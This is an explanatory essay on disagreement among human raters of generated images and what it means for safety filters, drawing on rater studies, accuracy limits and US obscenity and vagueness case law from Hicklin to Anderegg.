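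Small average differences can still change verdicts. Safety teams often ask only three to five people about each image, so the researchers simulated panels of five, drawn from one group or from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias images (about 6%) that panels drawn from everyone else usually passed. Which group is stricter varies by image. Black raters gave the highest scores overall, but Wang and colleagues mention one image involving a racial slur that every Black rater called safe and every non-Black rater called unsafe.

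All 637 raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke English fluently, had some education beyond school and had volunteered for studies with harmful content. The sample therefore left out people who avoid such material, who might well have given higher scores.

### Policy raters, classifiers and an imitation

The researchers also compared the majority verdict of the five policy raters with the verdicts of two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2. The raters' majority called 24% of the images unsafe, ShieldGemma 2 called 25% unsafe, and LlavaGuard 34%. All three called 51% of the images safe and 9% unsafe, and they disagreed on the other 40%. They agreed more than chance would predict. If they had flagged images independently at those rates, all three would have called about 38% safe and 2% unsafe.

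The three policy raters agreed least on what counts as unsafe bias. All three flagged only 16 of the 450 bias images, compared with 51 of the 300 explicit ones. They also missed many bias images that the larger panel of 637 raters had scored as harmful. But members of that panel often saw no violence in images that the policy raters had judged violent, according to an earlier analysis of the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024).

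To test whether a model could stand in for these people, the team asked a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, to score the images. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.02 with human scores, which is effectively zero. When the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a young Black woman, the average correlation rose to 0.23. Adding example ratings didn't raise it further. The rise is hard to interpret because only the prompts that named a group also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. The model may have improved simply because it learned which end of the scale was which. It was also tiny by current standards, so its poor results are little evidence of how well a leading model would do.

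### What the raters were judging

Some of the disagreement arose because raters were judging different things. Wang and colleagues read the raters' 5,372 comments and found that many raters had also judged what the writer of the prompt wanted, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Two raters may therefore label the same image and prompt differently even though they agree about the image.

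Some raters also read meaning into technical faults. One took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", while another wrote of a different image that the man "just has a bit of a distorted face". Better generators produce fewer such faults, so this source of disagreement should shrink. Nudity seemed to distract raters from other concerns, so a rater who noticed it might not record a stereotype in the same image. Raters mentioned fear in 233 comments, including some about images they did not consider harmful.

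A third of the raters left no comments, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, together over a third of all comments. Because participation was so uneven, the comments are poor evidence of how many people reason in these ways, though they are good evidence that some do.

### The limit on any single verdict

A filter gives one verdict on each image, so it will be wrong for some viewers whenever they disagree. If 70% of viewers find an image suggestive, the lowest possible error is 30%, which comes from blocking it, while releasing it would be wrong for 70%. If *s* is the share of viewers who find an image suggestive, the lowest possible error is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, and averaging this over all the images gives the limit for the whole collection. Suppose that viewers all agree on 60 of 100 images, split 80 to 20 on 30 of them, and split 60 to 40 on the other 10. The limit is 0.3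 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.10, so even the best possible filter would contradict a randomly chosen viewer on an average of one image in ten.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated such limits for existing collections of ratings. They scored a hypothetical "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer against individual raters, after correcting for careless answers. The oracle was right 79.5% of the time on web pages rated for how adult their content was, and 99.7% of the time on identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, a task with little room for opinion.

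Their best-known result concerns toxic comments. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best published classifier had scored 0.95 against majority labels, but the oracle scored only 0.73 against individual raters. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of viewers who found them toxic could score higher, because the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers. The oracle caught just 49% of individual judgments of "toxic" (its recall), so about half of those judgments came from people the majority had outvoted.

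These limits apply to agreement with individual viewers, but a filter could in principle perfectly follow a rule that sets a required share. If the rule forbids anything that at least half of viewers find suggestive, the filter is correct to block the image that 70% find suggestive, even though the other 30% disagree. If the required share is 80%, the filter must release that image, even though 70% of viewers find it suggestive.

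Training or testing such a filter requires knowing the viewer share, but small panels estimate it badly. When the true share is 70%, the majority of a panel of five random viewers is wrong about 16% of the time. When it is 60%, the majority is wrong about 32% of the time with five viewers and 15% with 25. Many of the "correct answers" for disputed images therefore depend on who happened to be on the panel. A classifier's score is no substitute for asking viewers. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of participants agreed about comments that Perspective, a widely used classifier, had rated 90% likely to be toxic.

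Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results whenever raters' differences reflect valid judgments. A mistake on an image that 90% of people would flag then lowers the score more than one on an image that 60% would flag, as it probably should. They also suggest comparing the classifier with panels of people. If it predicts the next person's answer as well as three people's combined judgments do, it counts as equivalent to three raters. Their advice changes if there is one true answer and raters differ only because they make errors. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would then score 90%, but so could one that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all the raters' errors and makes as many of its own.

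All of this assumes that the filter makes the same decision for every viewer. An operator could instead set a different threshold for each viewer, or choose explicitly whose judgments count, as Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) do with a method called jury learning.

### Telling noise from opinion

Some disagreement doesn't reflect a difference of view. People get tired, click the wrong button or misread the question, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out. Researchers can find out how often this happens by showing people the same item again later. People who were guessing will often change their answer, while those with a settled opinion will mostly repeat theirs.

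Gordon and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives an answer other than their usual one. With two possible answers, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is unusual, so the rate of self-contradiction is *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.176. These inconsistencies make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If 60% of answers were "toxic", the share of people who usually answer "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%, so much of the disagreement remains after correcting for them. On the adult web pages, the correction raised the oracle's accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement there was stable.

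In studies of pictures, too, people agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with other people's. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six people rate ambiguous images again after five months. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.67 between different people. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, agreement on how masculine or feminine a face looked was 0.87 within the same person and 0.79 between people, so they largely shared a standard. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so each person's opinions were fairly steady but differed much more from other people's. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* similarly attributes 59% to 75% of the stable variation in ratings of voices to private taste. Judgments of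 whether an image is "suggestive" are probably closer to those of dominance than of gender, though none of these studies tested it.

Rastogi and colleagues screened for careless raters by mixing in five harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog. This catches people who aren't looking, but it can't show how many of the remaining answers would change in a second round of ratings. Screening raters by their agreement with the rest of the group is riskier. *IMPLICIT-Bench* dropped a thirteenth rater whose scores correlated with the others' at only about 0.3 in both rounds, but this person may have consistently held an unusual view rather than been careless.

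Repeating the question also has a weakness, because a consistent misunderstanding looks like an opinion. A rater who judges the prompt instead of the picture will probably do so both times. Clearer instructions can help with that. For *Harm is not Universal* (2026), three raters checked generated images against a list of six specific errors based on a community's own guidelines. They agreed so well on 100 images per community that the researchers used a single rater for the rest. But Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which covers posts that raters disagreed about calling hateful or merely offensive, suggests a reason. In 73% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, the two had highlighted much the same words. They had apparently noticed the same evidence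 but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate. A classifier's accuracy on these posts stayed low whether it was trained on majority votes, on the full spread of votes or on each rater separately.

Even with good data, it therefore remains uncertain how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined about 10,750 texts, each judged offensive or not by five people. An off-the-shelf classifier was wrong 33% of the time. The most cautious estimate was that 41% of that error was unavoidable, while two other methods put the share above 60%.

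## Whose eyes does obscenity law use?

Judges had to choose among disagreeing viewers long before anyone built a filter. Obscenity is a viewer-defined category with more than 150 years of case law, much of it about who the viewer is. The choice has serious consequences in the United States, where the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not cover obscene works and people can go to prison for distributing them.

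### From the susceptible reader to the average person

In *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), an English court asked whether a publication tended to "deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences". American courts adopted this test, and the Supreme Court approved it in 1896. *Obscenity and Pornography*, a Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry, identifies two main problems with the test: a court could condemn a book for isolated passages, and it considered the effect on particularly susceptible people. A novel that would corrupt only a few susceptible readers was therefore legally obscene for all readers.

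Lower courts gradually softened the test, as Zoey Miller (2022), in *Do You Know It When You See It?*, recounts. One judge applied it but doubted that "mid-Victorian morals" still suited the present. The judges who cleared James Joyce's *Ulysses* considered the effect of the whole book, and a later court weighed a work's literary or scientific merit against its power to arouse. In *Roth v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court abandoned *Hicklin*. A work was now obscene if its dominant theme appealed to the prurient interest of "the average person, applying contemporary community standards". (A prurient interest in sex is a shameful or morbid one, as opposed to ordinary desire.)

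The average person is hypothetical and cannot testify, and the Justices could not agree on what that person would think. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), they overturned a cinema manager's conviction for showing a French film. Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it", and relied on his own viewing to decide that this film was not it. Two of his colleagues wanted a national standard, because sellers might stop selling if every town had a different one. Chief Justice Warren replied that nobody could prove that a national standard existed.

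From 1967 the Court simply reversed a conviction whenever at least five Justices, each applying a personal test, thought the material was protected. It decided 31 cases this way. Kinsley, an Ohio appeals judge, reports in *The Myth Revisited* (2026), a survey of obscenity prosecutions, that the Justices and their clerks routinely gathered to watch the films in full. This procedure had a definite set of viewers and a required share, five out of nine, but no publisher could know in advance how the Justices would vote.

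### The *Miller* test

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) replaced this practice with the test that still applies. The defendant had posted five unrequested brochures for illustrated sex books and a film to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. Under the new test, a work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

1. "the average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest;
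2. it shows or describes, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
3. as a whole, it "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

Jurors apply the standards of their own community to the first two conditions, although only the first mentions them. In *Miller* that community was the state of California. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Court let federal juries use local standards too, even when the defendant had mailed the material across the country. In *Smith v. United States* (1977), it held that a state legislature cannot set the standard for a federal jury. Iowa did not then ban selling such material to adults, but an Iowa jury could still find that it offended Iowans.

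In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court held that jurors must judge the third condition by whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, not by local standards. A book does not lose its value because a town dislikes it. A reasonable person might see value that only a minority of the public recognises, so no particular share of the public has to see it, and a poll cannot settle the question.

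Even for the local conditions, jurors have to estimate how an average member of the community would react rather than report their own reactions, so that neither a prudish juror nor an unshockable one decides the case. This may make them stricter, since the raters in the study by Wang and colleagues judged images more harmful to others than to themselves.

The Court accepted in *Miller* that verdicts would conflict, noting that "different juries may reach different results under any criminal statute". *Do You Know It When You See It?* gives examples. A federal appeals court in New England and a judge in New York City found *Deep Throat*, a pornographic film with a comic plot, obscene, but juries in Binghamton, New York, and Sioux Falls, South Dakota, did not. An earlier Swedish film, *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, mixed sex with politics and lost in court in about half of the jurisdictions where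 it played. A Maryland court called its intellectual content "strained and contrived", while a federal court in New York listened to film critics and cleared it. These splits do not prove that the communities had different standards, because two juries from the same town might also have disagreed.

Juries' freedom has limits, however. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), a Georgia jury had convicted a man for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream drama. The Supreme Court watched the film and reversed the conviction. The film dealt with sex throughout, but the camera did not dwell on sexual acts or genitals, so no jury could find it patently offensive, whatever the local standard. A work must contain "hard core" sexual conduct before the community's reaction matters. A filter could check for that much more easily than for offensiveness, since most people agree on whether a film shows intercourse.

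### Measuring a community's standards

Jurors usually have to guess what their neighbours think. The prosecution's expert in *Miller* was a police officer who had conducted a statewide survey of Californians and testified as an expert 26 times in the year before the trial. Daniel Linz and colleagues (1991), in *Estimating Community Standards*, used a more direct method for a prosecution in North Carolina. They showed material from the case to randomly selected adults from the county and asked about its prurient appeal and offensiveness. Most participants thought it violated neither standard.

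People who strongly object to pornography are probably less willing to watch it for a study, so Linz and colleagues may have overestimated the county's tolerance. But their method at least measures reactions to the films themselves, which is what the first two conditions are about. In a telephone survey about "explicit films" in general, people would have to imagine what the films contain.

Alan Miller's article *The Problem of Obscenity*, cited by Kinsley, argues that the community standards the test requires cannot and do not exist. This is plausible if a standard must be a view the whole community shares, since most of the disagreement about generated images was between individuals and very little was between groups. But Linz and colleagues could still estimate what share of viewers in a divided community find material obscene. The *Miller* test doesn't specify the required share, so even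 with a perfect survey, jurors would have to decide whether 55% is enough.

### Rules for particular audiences

Obscenity law judges some material by its appeal to the group it was made for, rather than to an average adult. In *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), a publisher of sadomasochistic books argued that his books could not be obscene because they would disgust the average person instead of arousing prurient interest. The Court replied that a work aimed at a particular sexual group should be judged by whether it appeals to that group's prurient interest. Otherwise a publisher could escape the law by making material that most people found repulsive.

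*Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) concerned a shopkeeper who sold two magazines to a 16-year-old boy. Adults had a right to buy them, but the Court allowed the state to ban their sale to anyone under 17. Whether a sale was legal therefore depended on the customer's age as well as the magazine. An online service cannot judge a customer's age as easily as a shopkeeper can. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites verify their users' ages.

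### Two towns and one website

Suppose an image is patently offensive when at least 50% of a community's adults find it so, and that it meets the other two conditions for obscenity everywhere. If 60% of adults in Ashford and 40% in Benton find it patently offensive, the image is obscene in Ashford and legal in Benton. If Benton has twice as many adults as Ashford, about 47% of adults across the two towns find it patently offensive, so a single standard for both would make the image legal in both.

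A publisher who uses the post can send the image to Benton and not to Ashford, but a website that shows everybody the same thing can't. If it releases the image, it risks prosecution in Ashford. Blocking the image breaks no law in Benton, but keeps it from the 60% of residents there whom it doesn't offend. Adding towns makes this worse, because the website has to worry about the strictest one, however unusual it is.

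Conviction in Ashford would not be certain. If jurors voted according to their own reactions, they would convict only if twelve randomly chosen residents were all offended, and the chance of that is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. But jurors deliberate, and they are supposed to vote on what the average resident would think, so the real chance of conviction could be far higher, and few companies would want to risk a criminal trial.

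The problem arose early in the internet's history. In 1994 a jury in Memphis, Tennessee, convicted Robert and Carleen Thomas over images that a postal inspector had downloaded from their electronic bulletin board in California, and an appeals court upheld the convictions. The Thomases had some control over their audience, because they approved each member. The New Republic pointed out that under a broader rule against "indecent" material online, language from Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America* that was routine in New York City might be actionable if somebody downloaded it in Tennessee.

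### *Ashcroft v. ACLU*

The U.S. Supreme Court Justices argued about this at length in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002). The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see material "harmful to minors", which it defined using a version of the *Miller* test. Publishers could protect themselves by checking ages, for example with a credit card. An appeals court blocked the Act solely because it relied on community standards, which the court thought would force every website to satisfy the most puritanical community in the country.

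Eight of the nine Justices voted to set that ruling aside. They agreed that the reference to community standards did not by itself make the Act unconstitutional, but they agreed on little else.

Justice Thomas, joined in full by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia, argued that anyone who sends material into a community must respect its standards, and that a publisher who wants only certain communities to judge the material can use a medium that reaches only those. He also noted that the challengers had not pointed to any exhibit whose legality would depend on which community judged it.

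Justice O'Connor agreed that the challengers had not shown enough variation between communities. But she thought it might be too much to expect internet speakers to control who receives their material, so a national standard was "necessary" for regulating obscenity online. Justice Breyer read the Act as already referring to the adults of the whole nation. MTSU quotes him as writing that applying every locality's standards would provide "the most puritan of communities with a heckler's veto" over everyone else.

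Justice Kennedy, with Justices Souter and Ginsburg, thought the burden on publishers was real, and wrote that the Act "makes the eavesdropper the arbiter of propriety on the Web". But he wanted the lower court to work out how much speech the Act covered before he would strike it down, because communities may disagree more about some questions than others. He also doubted that a national standard would solve the problem, since local jurors would still apply it, and even the government conceded that their decisions would vary.

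Only Justice Stevens would have kept the Act blocked on this ground. He argued that community standards were first used to protect speakers from the least tolerant members of society, but that on the internet they let a community that wants to be rid of certain material remove it for everybody.

Thomas's point about the missing exhibits is strong for hard-core pornography. Even Stevens assumed that the material in *Hamling* would be obscene in any community. The point is much weaker for a company's rule against "sexually suggestive" images, because that rule covers far milder material, on which communities have more room to differ. How much they would differ is uncertain. If towns differ on average as little as the demographic groups of raters did, the strictest town would change the verdict mainly on images that are already close to the required share.

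The Act never took effect, because courts later struck it down on other grounds. The Justices also relied on a finding from the 1990s that a website generally could not keep its content out of a particular place. Services can now estimate a user's location from an internet address, and some pornography sites have withdrawn from states that require age checks. Services therefore face less pressure to follow the strictest community's standards everywhere, although users can disguise their location or send an image on to somebody in Ashford. One federal appeals court required a national standard for online obscenity in 2009, another refused to in 2010, and Kinsley notes that the Supreme Court has not resolved the split.

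### How prosecutors use obscenity law now

Federal prosecutors have largely stopped using obscenity law against pornography made by and for adults. Kinsley reports 309 federal obscenity indictments from 1996 to 2006. For 2015 to 2023, her figures for the four main federal statutes add up to roughly 84 cases or charges: 54 for selling obscene material, about 26 for importing or transporting it, three for producing or transporting it for sale, and one for mailing it. She found that the recent federal cases all involved children, and that prosecutors often charged obscenity alongside child pornography.

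State prosecutors have moved towards cases with an individual victim, such as a former partner whose intimate pictures somebody has circulated. Kinsley found sixteen state cases involving adults in the past decade, compared with 25 in the fifteen years before. The yearly rate hardly changed, from about 1.7 to 1.6 (or 1.4 without two cases about probation violations), though she describes it as a slight decrease. She probably missed some cases, because there is no national register of them and she relied on legal databases, publications and interviews with lawyers. The locations have changed more clearly. Prosecutors once favoured conservative areas, where they expected stricter jurors, but the recent cases are more often in northern states such as Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania.

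In these newer cases, consent seems to matter more to prosecutors than the average person's sense of decency. A picture of an adult may look the same whether or not that person agreed to its release, and a community's reaction to the picture is poor evidence of consent.

Philosophers ask what happens to response-dependent concepts when the viewers change, and one of Kinsley's cases answers this for obscenity law. Gerald Belfer pleaded guilty to mailing an obscene advertisement in the 1960s. In 2018 he asked a federal court in Ohio to erase the conviction because the advertisement would not offend people by today's standards. The court refused because the relevant "contemporary" standards were those of 1962, the year of the charge, and nothing showed that the advertisement had been acceptable then.

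The Interstate Obscenity Definition Act would remove "contemporary community standards" from the federal definition of obscenity. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mary Miller introduced the bill in May 2025, after earlier versions had failed to pass. It would also replace patent offensiveness with whether a depiction of sexual acts has the "objective intent" to arouse. In theory, that would end the conflict between Ashford and Benton, but jurors would still have to infer intent from what they see. Congress also cannot redefine obscenity to punish works that the *Miller* test protects, because that test sets a constitutional limit.

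### Private possession: *United States v. Anderegg*

Whether the government can punish somebody over an obscene work also depends on where the work is. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, applied that rule to computer-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg with using an image generator on his own laptop to make obscene images of children who do not exist. The court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing them but left in place the charges of producing and distributing such images and of sending them to a minor.

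The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the generator from the internet. In the opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints at length, the judges replied that the charge still punished him for what he had at home, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also rejected the argument that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, because the reasoning in that case depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

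The harder question was whether an exception applied. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Supreme Court let states punish home possession of sexual images of real children, to protect the children whom the producers abuse. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it refused to extend that reasoning to images made without any real child. The government pointed out that the law in the 2002 case also covered material that was not obscene, whereas Anderegg's charge required obscenity. The Seventh Circuit answered that the government was offering the same justifications as in 2002, including that such images could help abusers groom children and make real abuse harder to prosecute. The Supreme Court had rejected each of them, so a lower court had to do the same.

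The judges were uneasy about this result because generated images have become so realistic. Two of the three wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for more guidance, and Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Court needs to clarify the law.

The decision probably does little to help a company that runs an online generator. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have somebody else supply it, and an online generator supplies every image it makes. The same obscene film can therefore be legal to keep but a crime to send, and inspecting the film cannot show whether its owner is keeping it or sending it.

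### What a jury can consider

A jury has to judge a work as a whole. *I Am Curious (Yellow)* contained explicit sex, but the court that cleared it also considered the politics, the style and the critics' testimony. A filter on an image generator usually has one picture and the request that produced it. If the picture is for page 40 of a graphic novel, the filter has no access to the other pages, and the user may not have made them yet. Kennedy raised a similar difficulty in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union*, asking whether the "whole" was a single image, a web page, a website or a set of linked sites, but nobody on the Court answered him.

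Jurors can also learn how someone used the work. In *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court emphasised that the seller had forced his brochures on people who had not asked for them, and it mentioned medical textbooks as an example of explicit pictures with a legitimate purpose. The same anatomical drawing could appear in such a brochure or in a textbook. A filter checks the drawing before it has appeared anywhere, so the request is the only clue to where it will go.

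A jury has this information because it decides after a particular person has sent a particular work to a particular audience. By then the audience has seen the work, so a trial cannot prevent the exposure that a filter is supposed to prevent. A trial may also fail to settle whether the work is obscene. Before the sender of the *Miller* brochures was convicted in Orange County, a judge in neighbouring Los Angeles County dismissed a case over the same brochures, at least partly because prosecutors had not produced evidence that state law required.

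## Is a rule defined by viewers too vague to enforce?

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can hold a law void for vagueness if the law doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Rules that depend on viewers' reactions look vulnerable on both grounds. Courts have struck down some of these rules and upheld others, and they haven't always explained the difference well.

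The doctrine binds only governments, so a company may write the policy for its image generator as vaguely as it likes. But its users can have the same two complaints about that policy. A vague law with heavy fines also affects what the company's filter blocks.

### Crime magazines and a noisy demonstration

The law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winters v. New York* (1948) banned magazines made up mainly of crime news or of stories and pictures of "bloodshed, lust or crime". Prosecutors used it against a New York City bookdealer who stocked *Headquarters Detective*. Read literally, the law also covered detective novels and war reporting, so New York's highest court limited it to collections of such stories "so massed as to become vehicles for inciting violent and depraved crimes".

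That category depends on what a magazine does to its readers. The Supreme Court heard arguments three times before reversing the conviction. The majority saw nothing of value in the magazines, but thought an honest distributor could not know when gory stories had become "massed" enough to incite crime. It also quoted a New Jersey court that had struck down a law against promoting hatred of racial and religious groups. Those judges had asked how a jury could decide when hatred was "aroused in the mind of the listener".

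Justice Frankfurter, joined by two colleagues in dissent, objected that the ruling would also invalidate similar laws in nineteen other states. He wrote that indefiniteness is "itself an indefinite concept" and that the majority could have written its opinion without opening the magazine. He had a point, because the U.S. Supreme Court left "obscene" and "lewd" alone on the grounds that criminal law had long used them, yet a newcomer to bookselling would hardly find them easier to apply than "massed".

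The U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) sets out the doctrine more fully. About 200 people had demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the grievances of its Black students. A court fined one of them, Richard Grayned, $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court said that a law must let an ordinary person know what it prohibits and give explicit standards to the people who enforce it. Otherwise police, judges and juries make basic policy case by case. A vague law about speech also leads people to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to.

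The Court called the question close but upheld the Rockford ordinance. A year earlier, in *Coates v. Cincinnati*, it had struck down a ban on groups who behaved on the sidewalk in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". Both ordinances depended on an audience's response, so depending on an audience doesn't in itself make a law vague. The Rockford ordinance concerned a particular school during lessons and a disruption that anyone could observe. Government witnesses described hundreds of students lining the windows and unusual numbers arriving late to class. The Cincinnati ordinance covered annoyance to any passer-by, and a person can be annoyed without showing it.

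The Court has sometimes treated enforcement as the more important of the two grounds. Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes *Smith v. Goguen* (1974), in which the Court called minimal guidelines for law enforcement "perhaps the most meaningful aspect" of the vagueness doctrine. That seems realistic, since few people read an ordinance before a demonstration.

Courts require laws about speech to be more precise than other laws because an overly cautious speaker deprives other people of the speech. Someone who is unsure whether a book is legal might not publish it, and then nobody can read it. Moving a stack of chemical drums because the law is unclear has little effect on anyone else.

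Overbreadth is a separate defect from vagueness. A law is overbroad if it forbids too much constitutionally protected speech, however clearly it does so. A ban on every picture of a human face, for example, would be clear but overbroad. Fixing vagueness can cause overbreadth, as when a rule replaces "suggestive" with "shows bare skin below the neck" and becomes much clearer but now covers photographs of swimmers. *Vagueness as Impossibility* points out that even a clear law leaves prosecutors free to choose whom to charge if it forbids a great deal of ordinary conduct.

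### Justice Brennan changes his mind

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the defendants argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that obscenity laws were vague because words like "obscene" and "lewd" do not mean "the same thing to all people, all the time, everywhere". Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, agreed that the words were imprecise but held that imprecision alone does not violate due process. A law must give "sufficiently definite warning", but a few doubtful borderline cases do not make it invalid. The Court had taken the same view of a lobbying law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954).

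By 1973 Brennan no longer believed his own answer. When the U.S. Supreme Court announced the *Miller* test for obscenity that year, he dissented in a companion case, *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*. He wrote that after sixteen years of trying, he had concluded that no available definition of obscenity, including the new one, could reduce the vagueness to a tolerable level. He argued that the meaning of terms like "prurient interest" varies with "the experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies of the person defining them".

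Brennan's best evidence was the Court's own record. In three obscenity cases in 1966, the Justices wrote fourteen separate opinions. Justice Black remarked at the time that not even the most learned judge could know whether a work was obscene before the Court ruled on it. A bookseller had to guess whether the statute covered a book and, if it did, whether the Constitution allowed that. Brennan's conclusion concerned willing adults, and he left room for states to protect children and non-consenting adults.

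*Roth*'s answer works if doubtful cases are rare, and how rare they are depends on what someone sells. Most of a generator's output is nowhere near the boundary, and a bookshop that sells cookery books never needs to know where the boundary is. But a cinema that shows erotic films has to decide which side of it each new release falls on. Brennan was describing the cinema's position, in which "I know it when I see it" is very little help.

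Later in 1973 another dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned a Georgia exhibitor whom a jury had just convicted over an acclaimed film with an Oscar-nominated actress. The film was presumably *Carnal Knowledge*, whose exhibitor had obeyed the law but was cleared only when his case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The dissent did not persuade the majority, which repeated *Roth*'s answer almost word for word in *Hamling* (1974), and that answer remains the law.

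### "Indecent" and "patently offensive" online

The Court was less forgiving when Congress borrowed part of the *Miller* test for the internet. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages or to show them "patently offensive" depictions of sexual or excretory activities or organs. Congress defined neither term and did not specify whether the material had to be offensive for minors or for the population as a whole.

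In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the government argued that "patently offensive" could not be vague because it came from *Miller*, the Court's earlier test for obscenity. The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) replied that *Miller* also requires state law to define the sexual conduct specifically, and sets two further conditions. A footnote compares the phrase to the word "trunk", which by itself could mean luggage, a swimming suit, part of a tree or an animal's nose, but is clear enough in a three-part description of an elephant. A moderation policy that copies "patently offensive" without the other parts of the test is vague for the same reason.

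In *Reno*, the Court struck down the challenged provisions of the Act because they suppressed too much speech between adults. It did not hold the Act void for vagueness. It said that, whether or not the Act was vague enough to violate due process, its ambiguities were a First Amendment problem, because they could frighten people out of lawful speech and each violation carried up to two years in prison. Eleven years later, though, the Court cited *Reno* as a case in which it had struck down a law for relying on the word "indecent".

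### Unclear rules and facts that are hard to prove

The later case, *United States v. Williams*, concerned a federal law against offering or requesting material in a way that reflects a belief that it is child pornography, or is meant to make someone else believe it is. An appeals court had found the law vague, giving the example of an email with a joking subject line and a photograph of toddlers asleep in their pyjamas. The sender might be a proud grandparent, a habitual joker or an abuser looking to trade.

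The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) disagreed. Whether somebody held a particular belief or intent may be hard to prove, but it is either true or false, and juries decide such questions every day. A law that requires proof of a fact is vague if there is "indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". The Court contrasted questions of belief and intent with whether conduct is "annoying" or "indecent", which it called "wholly subjective judgments without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings".

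Viewer-defined rules can fall on either side of this line. Compare two versions of one:

- **Rule A:** no sexually suggestive images.
- **Rule B:** no image that at least 50% of Ohio adults would call sexually suggestive after seeing it for ten seconds without a caption.

Two people who knew everything about an image, including how every adult in Ohio would react to it, could still disagree about whether it breaks Rule A. They would have to agree about Rule B, because it specifies the viewers, the conditions, the response and the share of viewers who must respond that way. The only difficulty in applying Rule B is finding out how those viewers would respond. The *Miller* test is somewhere between the two rules, because it specifies a community but not the share of its members who must respond a certain way.

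So Rule B seems to pass the test in *Williams*, even though "suggestive" is still just as subjective. It also limits arbitrary enforcement, since a police officer's own reaction to the image is irrelevant.

Fair notice is a harder problem, because the defendant in a case like *Williams* knows what he believed, but a person who posts a picture doesn't know what Ohioans would say about it. If she surveys 100 randomly chosen adults and wants no more than a 5% risk of publishing an image that is exactly at the limit, she can publish only if 41 or fewer call it suggestive. If the true share is 45%, the image is legal, but about three times in four more than 41 will call it suggestive and she will withhold it. A survey of 1,000 people would let her publish at up to about 47%, but few people will commission one before posting a picture. Rule B is therefore definite, but it still leads a careful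 publisher to withhold some legal images.

A legislature could reduce this problem by punishing only people who knew, or had good reason to know, that most viewers would object. That would protect honest publishers of borderline pictures, but it would also let through some images the legislature wanted to stop.

### Laws about how a picture looks

Some laws depend on whether a picture looks real. In 1996 Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. An appeals court found the phrase vague and overbroad. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck the provision down as overbroad, because it could have applied to mainstream films in which adult actors played teenagers. The Court did not decide whether the provision was vague.

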